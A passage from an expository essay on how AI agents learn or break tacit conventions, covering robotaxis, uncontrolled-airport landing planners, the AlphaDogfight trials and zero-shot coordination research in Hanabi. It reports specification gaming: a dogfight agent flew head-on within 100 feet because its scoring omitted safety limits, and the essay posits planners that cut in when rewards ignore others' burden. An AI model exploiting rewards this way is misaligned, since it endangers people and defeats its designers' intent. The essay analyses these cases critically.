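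The scale of a fleet strengthens his argument. A driver who decides that a rolling stop is harmless controls only one car and may be fined or hurt, whereas a company that makes the same decision in software applies it to thousands of cars. A San Francisco resident told Bindley that she made rolling stops herself when it was safe, but did not entirely trust a Waymo to judge the risk. A friend had told her of a Waymo making a rolling stop, although the company says its cars are designed to stop fully.

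Lewis's definition helps to separate these cases because it requires that people who follow a convention want the last person to follow it too. Drivers stuck behind a delivery truck do want the car in front to go around when the road is clear, and an oncoming driver has little reason to object if that car waits for a proper gap. But pedestrians don't want the last courteous driver to stop yielding at crosswalks. Failing to yield is common among drivers but makes things worse for pedestrians, so the argument from coordination doesn't support copying it. Nor does it support rolling through an empty junction, where there is nobody to coordinate with. Regulators sided with the law on rolling stops when they made Tesla remove them.

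A car that has learned to cross double lines to get around stopped trucks must still not do so when a truck has stopped for a child in the road. A person can often tell that a truck is making a delivery from its hazard lights, an open cargo door or a driver carrying boxes, but a rule that simply permits crossing the line leaves out those cues.

### The crash record

In December 2025 a Waymo spokeswoman told Bindley that the company's cars had driven 100 million driverless miles in five cities. Waymo reported 91% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or worse than human drivers have. Such a low figure would be very unlikely if the cars' misunderstandings with other road users often ended in serious injury. In November 2026 Waymo still maintained that its technology drastically reduces injury-causing crashes, according to Claims Journal.

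The figure can't settle every question about safety. Zipper (2026) argued a month later, in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, that nobody yet knew whether self-driving cars were safer than people. Deaths are especially hard to compare because they are much rarer than injuries. A little over one person dies on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would be expected to have had about one death over the distance Waymo gave, and even a record with no deaths could easily be chance.

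A crash rate also leaves out disruption to other people. Suppose one Waymo trip in 1,000 blocks a street and delays ten people by two minutes each. At half a million trips a week, that would make 500 blockages and about 167 hours of lost time each week, even if there were no crashes. If an ambulance crew were among the people delayed, the harm could be serious, but the crash rate still wouldn't include it. In December 2025, Waymos caused traffic jams during a power outage in San Francisco. A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society urged Waymo to explain what had happened in such incidents and how it would reduce the risk of similar ones.

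A car could even lower its crash rate by treating other people worse. If it stopped whenever the situation was unclear, it would rarely hit anyone, but the drivers behind would have to brake or swerve around it. If two of them crashed as a result, the crash might not count against the car. Other people's quick reactions can also hide a car's mistakes. The family in Brown's study jumped back onto the pavement, so an injury count would not include the encounter. The DMV evidently saw the freeway closures in a similar way, because it called the cars an imminent hazard although they had not yet hit any of the workers.

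### People who take advantage of a cautious car

Other road users also adapt to robotaxis. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), the urban planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball compared crossing the road to the game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way but both lose badly if neither does. Pedestrians usually give way to human drivers, who might be distracted, drunk or unwilling to stop. They would have much less to fear from a car designed to be reliably cautious.

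Suppose that getting across without waiting is worth 1 point to a pedestrian, waiting is worth 0 and getting hit is worth −100. If the car fails to stop with probability *q*, stepping out has an expected value of (1 − *q*) − 100*q*, or 1 − 101*q*, which is positive when *q* is below about 1%. If 5% of human drivers would fail to stop, the expected value is −4.05, so the pedestrian waits. With a car that fails to stop once in 10,000 times, it is 0.99, so the pedestrian goes. A driver deciding whether to cut in front of a robotaxi can reason the same way, except that the risk is a dented door rather than an injury.

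Millard-Ball concluded that pedestrians could behave with impunity around autonomous cars. He thought this might help make city neighbourhoods more pedestrian-friendly, but it would also slow the cars in urban traffic and make people less keen to use them. His argument holds only if pedestrians can recognise a self-driving car and trust it to stop. Waymo's cars are easy to recognise, and because they share software, a person who learns how one behaves learns something about the whole fleet.

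Two accounts from the street fit part of this prediction. Bindley writes that the older Waymos were certain to let in a driver who was trying to get around a turning car, and that they waited for others when they reached a stop sign together. A Slashdot commenter described a Waymo stuck at a three-way stop for at least five minutes while a crowd walked to a parking garage, with five or six cars trapped there. Neither account shows that people behaved differently because the car was driverless, and a crowd that size might have held up a courteous human driver too.

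Waymo's move towards assertive driving gives pedestrians a reason to wait, because the cars now sometimes keep going. But Fowler's results suggest that it may also encourage a dangerous habit. When he stood with one foot in the crosswalk, the cars drove past about seven times in ten, but he could get them to stop by darting into the street. If other pedestrians learn to step out suddenly for robotaxis, they may also do it in front of human drivers, who might not stop in time.

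## Aircraft: traffic patterns without a tower, and simulated air combat

Drivers who misread each other can usually stop, but pilots coming in to land can't, so they have to settle who lands first while they are still some distance from the runway. According to *Predicting Like A Pilot* (Patrikar, Moon and colleagues, 2021), only about 4% of the nearly 20,000 active airports in the United States have a control tower. At the others, pilots settle the order themselves by flying a shared route around the runway and telling each other by radio where they are.

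### The traffic pattern

The shared route, called the traffic pattern, is a rectangle with the runway on one of its long sides. Pilots usually take off and land into the wind, so the direction in which they use the runway depends on the wind.

After take-off, an aircraft climbs straight ahead on the upwind leg. It turns left onto the crosswind leg, then left again onto the downwind leg, which runs parallel to the runway in the opposite direction to landing. After passing the end of the runway, it turns left onto the base leg and left again onto the final leg, which leads to touchdown. Arriving aircraft normally join the downwind leg at an angle of 45 degrees.

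The names of the legs keep radio calls short. A pilot who announces "left downwind" tells everyone where the aircraft is, which way it is heading and which turn comes next.

The pattern is a convention in Lewis's sense. Pilots fly it because other pilots do, and it could have been different, since some airports use right turns. Only part of it is unwritten. The table shows roughly where each element comes from.

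| What pilots do | Status |
|---|---|
| Turn left in the pattern, unless the airport indicates right turns | Federal regulation |
| Turn right when meeting another aircraft head-on | Federal regulation |
| Give way to an aircraft on final approach | Federal regulation |
| Join the downwind leg at 45 degrees | Official advice |
| Announce position and intentions by radio | Official advice at most airports without a tower |
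| Choose a runway when there is no wind | Often local habit |
| Use local landmarks in radio calls | Local habit |

The head-on rule picks one of the two solutions to the two-driver game from the first section. Another regulation gives the right of way to the lower of two aircraft approaching to land, but forbids its pilot from using this to cut in front of an aircraft on final approach. A policy that had learned only the first half of that rule would have a reason to descend below other aircraft to gain the right of way.

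Patrikar and colleagues note that the official guidance specifies only the traffic pattern's general shape, direction and altitude. Pilots vary the rest according to their experience, their aircraft, the weather and the other traffic. Nobody enforces the pattern as a whole, but pilots expect each other to follow it.

### One arrival

Suppose the wind at Pittsburgh-Butler Regional Airport is blowing from the east. Pilots are landing eastwards, and because they turn left, the pattern lies north of the runway. One aircraft is on the downwind leg and another is on base. A third arrives from the north, 10 km from the western end of the runway, where it will touch down. Its pilot would normally do the following:

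1. Announce the aircraft's position and the intention to land, and listen for replies.
2. Fly to the north-east side of the pattern and descend to pattern altitude before reaching it.
3. Join the middle of the downwind leg at 45 degrees, behind the aircraft already there.
4. Follow that aircraft around, slowing down or flying a longer downwind leg if the gap is too small.
5. Turn onto base and final, and announce each turn.

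If the downwind leg is 1.5 km from the runway, this route is about 16 km long. A policy that minimised distance would head straight for a point on the final leg 1 km from the runway, flying about 11 km in total. At 160 km/h, the shorter route would save nearly two minutes.

The direct route crosses the downwind leg near the point where pilots turn onto base. An aircraft taking it approaches from their right, while they are probably looking left towards the runway. The newcomer then flies alongside the aircraft on base and turns onto final ahead of it. The pilot on base has to break off the landing and fly the whole pattern again, and the pilot behind has to make room.

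A penalty for collisions might not discourage this, because the other pilots prevent the collision by giving way. As with the drivers who cut in, the reward doesn't account for the burden on others.

### Recordings from Butler

Patrikar and colleagues wanted to predict where pilots near an airport without a tower would go next. To gather examples, they placed a receiver at one such airport, Pittsburgh-Butler, which has a single runway, and collected 111 days of data between September 2020 and April 2021. Most of the positions came from transponders that broadcast an aircraft's location, and a radar-based service supplied positions for some aircraft without one. They added the wind and other weather from the airport's reports and published the dataset as TrajAir.

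The recorded tracks form two clear lobes, one for each landing direction, with considerable variation around them. A model can therefore learn both the pattern and how loosely pilots follow it. It can also learn from the weather data that the wind determines which lobe to use, whereas a model without that data would have to infer the lobe from the other aircraft.

TrajAir does not include radio calls, so a pilot who extends the downwind leg because someone has just announced a long final looks the same in the data as one who turned late. The earlier recordings of drivers similarly showed the cars' movements but not the drivers' hand waves. TartanAviation (2024), a larger collection from some of the same researchers, does include radio speech.

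### A planner that looks ahead

Navarro, Patrikar and colleagues (2023), in *SoRTS*, used the TrajAir recordings to build a planner that could land among human pilots. A model trained on the recordings predicts what a pilot would do, but only a short time ahead, so following its predictions alone can lead the aircraft into danger. SoRTS therefore uses the model to guide a tree search, which simulates many sequences of actions before choosing one.

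The planner chooses among 252 manoeuvres, each a combination of airspeed, vertical speed and turn lasting 20 seconds. It simulates its own manoeuvre, then a response from the nearest aircraft, then its own next manoeuvre, and so on. It discards any branch that ends in a collision. To decide which manoeuvre *a* to explore from situation *s*, it uses the score

*U*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) + 2*P*<sub>S</sub>(*s*, *a*) + 5*P*<sub>R</sub>(*s*, *a*).

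*Q* is the average value of the positions the manoeuvre has led to so far, where each position's value is based on how often pilots in TrajAir flew there in similar wind. *P*<sub>S</sub> is higher for manoeuvres that a pilot in this traffic is likely to make, according to the prediction model, and falls as the search tries them repeatedly. *P*<sub>R</sub> is higher for manoeuvres that fit a reference path, which comes from a library of recorded flights that followed the official guidance. Rules written in temporal logic could supply the reference instead.

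Suppose two aircraft are about to merge. Cutting in has a *Q* of 0.6, a *P*<sub>S</sub> of 0.05 and a *P*<sub>R</sub> of 0.1, so it scores 1.2. Yielding has a slightly worse *Q* of 0.5, but a *P*<sub>S</sub> of 0.3 and a *P*<sub>R</sub> of 0.2, so it scores 2.1 and the planner explores it first. Both manoeuvres avoid a collision, and their scores differ mostly because of the recorded behaviour of pilots.

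### Twenty-six pilots

Navarro and colleagues tested the SoRTS planner with 26 certified pilots, who averaged 986 flight hours. Three were students and one was an airline pilot. Each flew a realistic simulator and tried to land while a second aircraft approached the same runway from another direction. A competent human flew the second aircraft in one trial, SoRTS in another, and a simpler planner in a third. The three trials had the same starting positions and ran in random order.

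The simpler planner is a useful comparison because it used the same prediction model and reference path. At each step, it took the manoeuvre with the best weighted average of the two, without looking further ahead.

After each landing, the participants rated the other pilot on a five-point scale. SoRTS and the human received ratings that did not differ significantly for efficiency (following the official guidance and flying smoothly) or safety (being predictable and comfortable to fly with). The simpler planner scored significantly lower than both. In one trial, it cut short its approach to the runway. In another, where the participant had not followed the pattern, it crossed over the runway twice, while SoRTS still landed properly.

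The study had only 26 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest difference between SoRTS and the human. In the flight data, SoRTS did stray significantly further from the reference path than the human did. SoRTS, the human and the simpler planner did not differ significantly in how long they spent within 300 metres of the participant's aircraft. The evidence that SoRTS is safer than the simpler planner therefore comes mainly from the pilots' impressions.

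Those impressions may not have tracked danger closely. Participants' trust in the other pilot correlated at 0.92 with their own comfort and 0.77 with the other pilot's predictability, but only −0.56 with the collision risk they perceived. An aircraft can evidently gain a lot of trust by doing what people expect.

The researchers also ran simulations in which every aircraft used the same planner. An aircraft failed if it came within 200 metres of another, went off track or ran out of time.

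| Aircraft landing | SoRTS: landed (%) | SoRTS: too close (%) | Simpler planner: landed (%) | Simpler planner: too close (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.5 | 4.0 | 88.0 | 12.0 |
| 3 | 86.3 | 12.7 | 74.7 | 18.0 |
| 4 | 86.0 | 13.0 | 74.0 | 18.5 |
| 5 | 81.8 | 16.4 | 69.4 | 21.2 |

With five aircraft, about one in six SoRTS aircraft came too close to another, although all of them had learned the same traffic pattern. That rate would be far too high for a real airport. One likely reason they came too close is that the search tree covers only the planner's own aircraft and its nearest neighbour.

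SoRTS also received perfect information about where the other aircraft were and what they intended to do. Real pilots get much of this information from the radio, and some make mistakes in their calls or have no radio. The 2023 study is good evidence that a planner can learn to fly the pattern acceptably with one other aircraft nearby, in the conditions it was built for.

### Who has to give way to a drone

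SoRTS takes its place in the traffic pattern like any other aircraft, but US rules don't give small drones equal standing. Under Part 107, the federal rules for small drones that took effect in 2016, a drone must yield to all other aircraft and must not interfere with an airport's traffic pattern. This makes coordination easy for the crewed pilot, who can carry on as if the drone weren't there. The drone's operator has to do all the adapting, normally while keeping the drone in sight.

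Long-distance deliveries don't fit this arrangement well, because nobody on the ground can watch the drone for the whole trip. In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed new rules, Part 108, for drone flights beyond the operator's sight. Drones would still yield to aircraft that broadcast their position and to aircraft taking off from or landing at an airport. But in much of the remaining low-altitude airspace, a crewed aircraft that was not broadcasting its position would have to yield to the drone.

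Pilots' organisations, including the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, objected to this reversal. They argued that a pilot can hardly give way to a small drone that is almost impossible to see from a moving cockpit. Some older aircraft also have no electrical system to power a transmitter. The pilots wanted drones to carry equipment that detects every aircraft, whether or not it broadcasts.

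The objection is strong because a rule about who yields works only if whoever must yield can tell that the other aircraft is there. Supporters of the proposal can reply that a transmitter is a cheap way to make crewed aircraft visible, and that small drones have difficulty detecting aircraft that aren't transmitting. A final rule could differ from the proposal on this point. Either way, a planner trained on recordings of crewed aircraft would not learn its own legal position from them, because none of the recorded aircraft was a drone that had to keep clear of everyone.

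### A simulated dogfight

Fighter pilots have their own rules for flying close together. When they practise dogfights, they try to beat each other but also have to get home safely. In 2020, an agent was trained by reward in a simulation where the only aim was to beat the opponent.

*AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition of the same name run for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Eight teams built agents to fly a simulated F-16 against one opponent. An agent from a small company, Heron Systems, won the final in August 2020. It then won 5–0 against a human F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's Weapons Instructor Course.

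Heron had trained its agent in billions of simulated fights against a league of 102 other agents, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA*. In the earlier rounds, the agent immediately turned towards its opponent and flew straight at it while firing. The Center for Public Integrity reports that it veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. In training, human pilots normally may not come within 500 feet of each other or attack head-on. Aviation Week reports that they may not attack from more than 135 degrees off the target's tail, where 180 degrees is head-on.

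These limits are written rules, so the agent did not break a tacit convention. Pilots' understanding of why the rules exist may be closer to tacit. The rules help prevent collisions, but the Center for Public Integrity also gives a combat reason. A pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris and lose an engine. An agent given the number 500 would learn the limit but not this reason for it.

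The simulation included neither the limits nor a reason to respect them. It modelled the gun as a narrow cone in front of the aircraft. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, give the damage per second to an opponent in the cone at a distance of *d* feet as

*D* = (3000 − *d*) / 2500, for *d* between 500 and 3,000.

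The damage rate was 0.2 at 2,500 feet, 0.8 at 1,000 and 1 at 500, so an agent scored more by flying closer from any direction. Inside 500 feet the rate was zero. An agent therefore gained no points by coming within 100 feet, but the scoring didn't reward turning away earlier either. Heron used several rewards of its own in training, so the scoring can't fully explain its agent's behaviour.

Pope and colleagues built Lockheed Martin's agent, which came second and also beat a Weapons Instructor Course graduate 5–0. The tactics its component policies learned depended heavily on their rewards. One policy earned reward for getting behind the opponent, an idea taken from fighter pilots, and learned to do that. Two others earned reward for pointing at the opponent from any angle, and learned to attack from all sides, including head-on.

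Both 5–0 results are consistent with the effect of self-play on conventions, because a duel is close to a two-player zero-sum game, and an agent doesn't need to share a convention with its opponent to win one. The training rules serve a different purpose, which both pilots share even while they fight.

The human pilot didn't keep strictly to the rules either. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who managed the programme, told Aviation Week that both aircraft "were violating routinely". Banger still thought his training had held him back, because he was uncomfortable risking a collision or taking a head-on shot, and the agent exploited this. The agent also had perfect information about both aircraft, which Banger lacked and which DeMay and colleagues describe as unrealistic. In the last fight he manoeuvred more aggressively and survived longer, but still lost.

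The limits would not apply in a real war, and Banger said he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take that shot at an enemy. The agent's behaviour was therefore wrong for a training flight but possibly useful in combat. An agent meant for both training and combat must be able to distinguish between them.

### From the simulator to a real jet

DARPA's wider programme, Air Combat Evolution, then moved to real aircraft, where a pass at 100 feet could kill people. In December 2022, agents first flew its test aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 that carries two safety pilots. In September 2023, the agents flew it in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot.

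By then the programme had added the missing rules. Defense News reports that the agents in the early simulations had not yet been trained to follow combat training rules or to avoid breaking the jet. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that limits on overstressing the airframe were added before the live flights. Johns Hopkins APL, which had built the AlphaDogfight simulation, put training rules and safety protocols into the software that connected the agents to the aircraft. It also monitored compliance before a May 2024 flight carrying the Secretary of the Air Force.

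*Autonomy for the World*, from Heron's later owner, Shield AI, gives the most specific account of the training. The criteria for breaking off a fight included going below 10,000 feet or coming within 1,000 feet of another aircraft. Shield AI wanted almost no violations and a kill rate above 90% when its agent started with the advantage.

Pilots also found that these limits did not keep the agent from closing in too fast for a gunshot in early flights. They suggested a rule of thumb that ties closing speed to distance. As with Le'Veon Bell and the blinkers, the practice was stated after it had been broken. The engineers added the rule to the training, and Shield AI says precision and safety improved immediately, though it gives no figures.

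None of these accounts explains how the training treated a violation. The developers could have subtracted points, ended the simulated fight, or blocked the forbidden action before it reached the controls. An agent that loses points for coming too close may still come too close when a kill earns more points, whereas an agent whose commands are blocked may never learn to keep its distance by itself.

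The aircraft also had a safety system that did not depend on the agent. Its "safety trips", which date from the late 1990s, monitor more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controls, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot.

Colonel James Valpiani, who led the Air Force Test Pilot School, said that no training rules were violated in the test campaign, in a statement quoted in The Debrief's *DARPA's Groundbreaking "ACE" Program and X-62A Becomes First AI-Controlled Jet to Dogfight*. According to Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, the safety pilots never had to switch the agent off during the dogfights, though this does not rule out that an automatic safety system switched it off.

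The flights seem to have stayed well outside the limit that the AlphaDogfight agent ignored. Kohler reports that the aircraft came as close as 2,000 feet, which is four times the normal training minimum. This was not an especially cautious distance, since at the 1,200 miles per hour that officials gave, two aircraft flying at each other would cover it in little more than a second. But there is little evidence of how the agents would behave at 600 feet with a chance of a kill. Officials also declined to say who won, so it isn't possible to judge how much the rules reduced the agents' fighting performance.

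In Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024), Valpiani defined trust in the programme as compliance with "well-codified norms". He added that the agents sometimes behaved in ways the testers didn't expect. A count of violations can't include that behaviour if no rule describes it.

A later experiment on the X-62A used a separate filter to enforce safety limits instead of relying on the agent. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes the filter, which sits between the pilot and the controls, whoever the pilot is, and reports test flights from September 2024. A human pilot flew these tests and at times deliberately tried to break the safety limits. The filter passed all 14 tests.

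The method behind it, called a control barrier function, limits how fast a safety margin may shrink. If *h* is the margin, the filter allows only commands that keep the rate of change of *h* at or above −*αh*, where *α* is a constant. With a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and an *α* of 0.1 per second, an aircraft may descend at up to 200 feet per second at 12,000 feet, up to 50 at 10,500 feet, and not at all at 10,000 feet. The pilots' rule of thumb about closing speed has much the same form.

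A filter like this could have kept the AlphaDogfight agent 500 feet from its opponent, because engineers can specify that limit as a number. It would do less for the aircraft arriving at Butler, because an aircraft that kept a minimum distance from the one on base could still turn onto final first and make the other pilot fly the pattern again.

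## Training agents to depend on no arbitrary convention

Limits and filters stop an agent from doing particular things, such as flying too close. Some researchers have tried a more general remedy, training agents that don't rely on private conventions at all. Their aim is zero-shot coordination, in which an agent works well with a partner it never encountered in training and has no time to adapt to. Much of the evidence comes from a card game.

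### Hanabi

In Hanabi, each player sees everyone's cards except their own. The players work as a team to build a stack in each of five colours, from rank 1 to rank 5, and the team scores a point for each card added, up to 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. Each hint uses one of eight shared tokens, which players regain mainly by discarding. If a player plays a card that doesn't fit, the team loses one of its three lives, and under the usual scoring a team that loses all three scores zero.

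Because hints are scarce, players gain a lot by giving them extra meaning. If two partners name a card's colour only when the card is playable, "green" means "this card is green, so play it". Using a colour to mean "keep this card" would also work, as long as both partners followed that convention.

Agents that train together invent arbitrary meanings for their actions. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that named one particular colour to tell its partner to discard the first card. An agent from a separate training run took the same hint to mean that it should play the second card.

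### Cross-play in detail

To measure how much agents depend on such meanings, researchers run the same training method *n* times with different random numbers. Let *J*(*i*, *j*) be the average score when the first player comes from run *i* and the second from run *j*. Then

self-play score = (1/*n*) Σ *J*(*i*, *i*),

cross-play score = (1/(*n*(*n* − 1))) Σ *J*(*i*, *j*), summed over all *i* ≠ *j*.

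A large difference between the self-play and cross-play scores means that the agents rely on something they share only with their training partners. Twelve agents trained with SAD, a strong self-play method for Hanabi, were all excellent with their own partners, scoring 23.97 in self-play, but they scored only 2.52 in cross-play.

Ordinary cross-play pairs agents trained with different random seeds, but agents built by two separate companies would differ in more than their seeds, so the test might overstate how well a method works. To check this, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, wrote 22 versions of one training method, with different network designs and settings, and kept the 11 that played competently. In another cooperative game, agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from different versions. Ordinary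 cross-play was therefore good enough here, although the check covers only one game and one method.

### Other-Play

Wolski and colleagues checked Other-Play, a method that Hu and colleagues introduced in 2020 with a game about levers. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, they both get its points, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers are worth 1 point each, and the tenth is worth 0.9.

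Self-play settles on one of the nine levers that pay 1, because two copies of an agent can always match. But agents from separate runs choose the same lever only a ninth of the time, so they average 0.11. They would do far better with the lever that pays 0.9, since it is the only one they can both single out.

Self-play looks for a pair of policies π₁ and π₂ that maximises the score *J*(π₁, π₂). Other-Play instead maximises

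the average of *J*(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all φ in Φ.

Here Φ is the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged, such as swapping two levers that both give a reward of 1, and φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after one of these relabellings. In training, each agent sees the game with its labels shuffled in this way. If an agent always pulls what it sees as lever 3, its partner could end up at any of the nine levers that give 1, and the pair's average reward is 0.11. The shuffles never move the lever that gives 0.9, so the agents learn to pull it.

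In Hanabi, the colours are interchangeable. Shuffling them during training raised SAD's cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32 and left its self-play score almost unchanged. Training the agent to also predict whether its cards are playable raised the cross-play score to 17.65 without shuffling and 22.07 with it.

Hu and colleagues (2020) then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with the team's best Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, and lost all their lives in 45% of games with the first and 85% with the second. The study is small, but it is more informative because the self-play agent had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed only in their random numbers. A good cross-play score therefore doesn't guarantee good results with people.

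Some private conventions survive the shuffling. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are shuffled. Colours and ranks are also not interchangeable, so an agent can still prefer one type of hint. In later tests, Other-Play agents consistently used rank hints to tell their partners to play a card. They averaged 22.81 points with an agent that did the same, but 4.05 with one whose training had favoured colour hints. The developer also has to tell the algorithm which labels are interchangeable, which is easy for playing cards but much harder for a city street.

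The two-driver game shows a more basic limit of Other-Play. Left and right are interchangeable in the game, so under Other-Play the partner keeps to each side half the time, and driving on either side averages −4.5. If stopping is worth 0, the agent learns to stop. It would avoid crashes in any country, but it would also stop for every oncoming car, even where all the other drivers know which side to take.

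### Off-belief learning

In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) changed what an agent infers from its partner's past actions. In self-play, an agent works out what its cards might be by assuming that a partner much like itself chose the hint, and this inference is how private meanings arise. In off-belief learning, the agent instead assumes that a fixed policy, π₀, chose all past actions and that the policy it is now learning, π₁, will choose all future ones.

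At level 1, π₀ acts at random. A random partner is equally likely to name the colour green whether or not the green card is playable, so the agent learns from the hint only that the card is green. The agent still expects its partner to act sensibly from now on, which gives it a reason to pass on useful facts.

The researchers illustrate this with a game for two players, Alice and Bob. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one costs them 10. Bob can also decline to guess, for 0.5 points. Alice has three options:

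- Switch on a light, which costs nothing.
- Pay 5 points to remove a barrier, so that Bob can see the pet.
- End the game for 1 point.

Self-play agents use the light as a code and earn 10 points. But "on" means "cat" in some runs and "dog" in others, so agents from separate runs win 10 about half the time and lose 10 otherwise. A level-1 Bob treats the light as random. Guessing would then average 0 points, so Bob declines to guess and the pair gets 0.5. If Alice removes the barrier, the pair earns 10 − 5 = 5 points. That makes it her best choice, and it works with a Bob from any run.

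A level-2 agent interprets past actions as if a level-1 agent had chosen them. Level-1 agents tend to share useful facts, so a level-2 agent can infer that a card is probably useful if its partner used a hint on that card. A level-3 agent interprets past actions as if a level-2 agent had chosen them, and so on. The researchers proved that each π₀ leads to exactly one π₁ once the developer has fixed how much randomness the policy keeps, so separate training runs should in principle reach the same policy.

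The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi. The last column gives scores from games with a clone that the researchers trained on records of human play.

| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With the human clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
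| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 loses about three points in self-play by taking hints literally, but its score barely drops when its partner comes from another run. The higher levels recover the three points and still work with partners from other runs. Level 4 scores seven points less with the clone than in cross-play, though some of that loss may be due to the clone's own mistakes.

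The proof applies to games in which players take turns. When two drivers choose a side at the same moment, there are no past actions to reinterpret, and Hu and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that their method is then identical to self-play.

### Training with varied partners

An agent can also learn to cope with many conventions instead of avoiding them. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) did this with a method called Fictitious Co-Play, tested in the *Overcooked* kitchens. They trained 32 agents by self-play, each from a different random seed, and saved each one untrained, halfway to its final score and fully trained. They then trained a new agent with all 96 saved versions as partners. The partners no longer learned, so only the new agent adapted.

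When paired with a model trained to imitate people, the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered 10.6 dishes per game, but only 4.7 if its training left out the two earlier, less skilled versions of each partner. In games with 114 people, the full agent scored higher than agents trained by self-play or with such a model, and people preferred it as a partner. It used both cooking pots about as evenly as people did, whereas the other agents strongly favoured one.

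A pool of partners helps only if it contains behavior close to what people do. Suppose people follow five independent conventions with two options each, and every partner settles on one of the 32 possible combinations at random. A pool of 32 fully trained partners has about a 64% chance of including the human combination. With ten conventions, and so 1,024 combinations, the chance falls to about 3%. An agent may not need to meet the exact combination, since it could learn about each convention from different partners. But Strouse and colleagues warned that complex games might need an unrealistically large pool.

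Random starting points may also produce less variety than this calculation assumes. According to *PopGen* (2026), the partners in a Fictitious Co-Play pool for *Overcooked* mostly fetched onions, and the agent trained with them scored zero with its worst new partner. Larger pools from a method designed to vary behaviour raised the worst score. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) adds random extra rewards during training to give each partner its own habits. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* that varied partners often aren't enough. They vary the situations by blocking some situations during training.

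In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that agents still develop private conventions when they train with a single partner in a huge variety of kitchens. Jha and colleagues' 2025 work with such agents had seemed to make varied partners unnecessary. Of several agents trained this way, some carried onions clockwise around a ring-shaped kitchen and others went anticlockwise. In a simpler game, where two agents had to meet at one of two goals, agents trained this way did well with familiar partners. With new partners and new goal locations, they scored about half as much as an agent that had trained with both varied partners and varied locations.

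Zhang and colleagues also trained their agent to predict what would happen next, which requires anticipating its partner. In games with 73 people, it scored higher than five competing agents in two kitchens it had never trained in, and the players rated it the most adaptable. The researchers note that the variety of its training still limits its performance. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) describes a way to make that variety more humanlike by building training partners with human limits on perception and movement. These partners behave somewhat like real players but vary less, and the planned test with people has not yet been run.

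### The convention gap

A low cross-play score reveals that agents had a private convention, but not what it was or whether people share it. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, proposed a more direct measure for Hanabi. Each time someone plays a card, a program calculates the probability that the play will fail, using only the literal content of the hints and the cards the player can see. The convention gap is

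average predicted failure rate − actual failure rate.

Suppose hints have narrowed a card to red or blue and to a rank from 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so the player needs a red 2 or a blue 4. Eight possible cards remain after excluding the copies the player can see. One is a red 2 and two are blue 4s, so the predicted failure rate is 5/8, or 62.5%. If players in this position fail only 10% of the time, they must be getting information from something other than the hints and the visible cards.

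The gap provably tends to zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the partner's choices convey nothing beyond their literal content, and the player uses only what happened in the game. In simulations that met all three conditions, the gap was −0.01 percentage points over about two million plays.

They then measured the gap for 425 human games from the website hanab.live and for off-belief agents, including a fifth level that the original paper had not reported.

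| Players | Predicted failures (%) | Actual failures (%) | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 7.8 | 6.3 | 1.57 |
| Level 2 | 15.4 | 3.0 | 12.40 |
| Level 3 | 19.1 | 2.2 | 16.91 |
| Level 4 | 22.3 | 2.5 | 19.88 |
| Level 5 | 24.1 | 2.4 | 21.68 |
| People | 31.4 | 5.3 | 26.16 |

Higher levels play cards that look riskier on the literal evidence, but fail less often than level 1. To find out why, Fukushima and Puphal took the gap between the failure rate expected from the literal evidence and the actual rate, and broke it down by situation in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (October 2026). About three quarters of level 5's gap came from cards it played immediately after its partner had named their colour. By the literal evidence, 41.1% of these plays should have failed, but only 0.8% did. Level 5 had in effect learned that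 naming a card's colour means "play it". People had almost the same gap in this situation, at 40.9 percentage points compared with 40.3 for level 5.

### Hints about a different card

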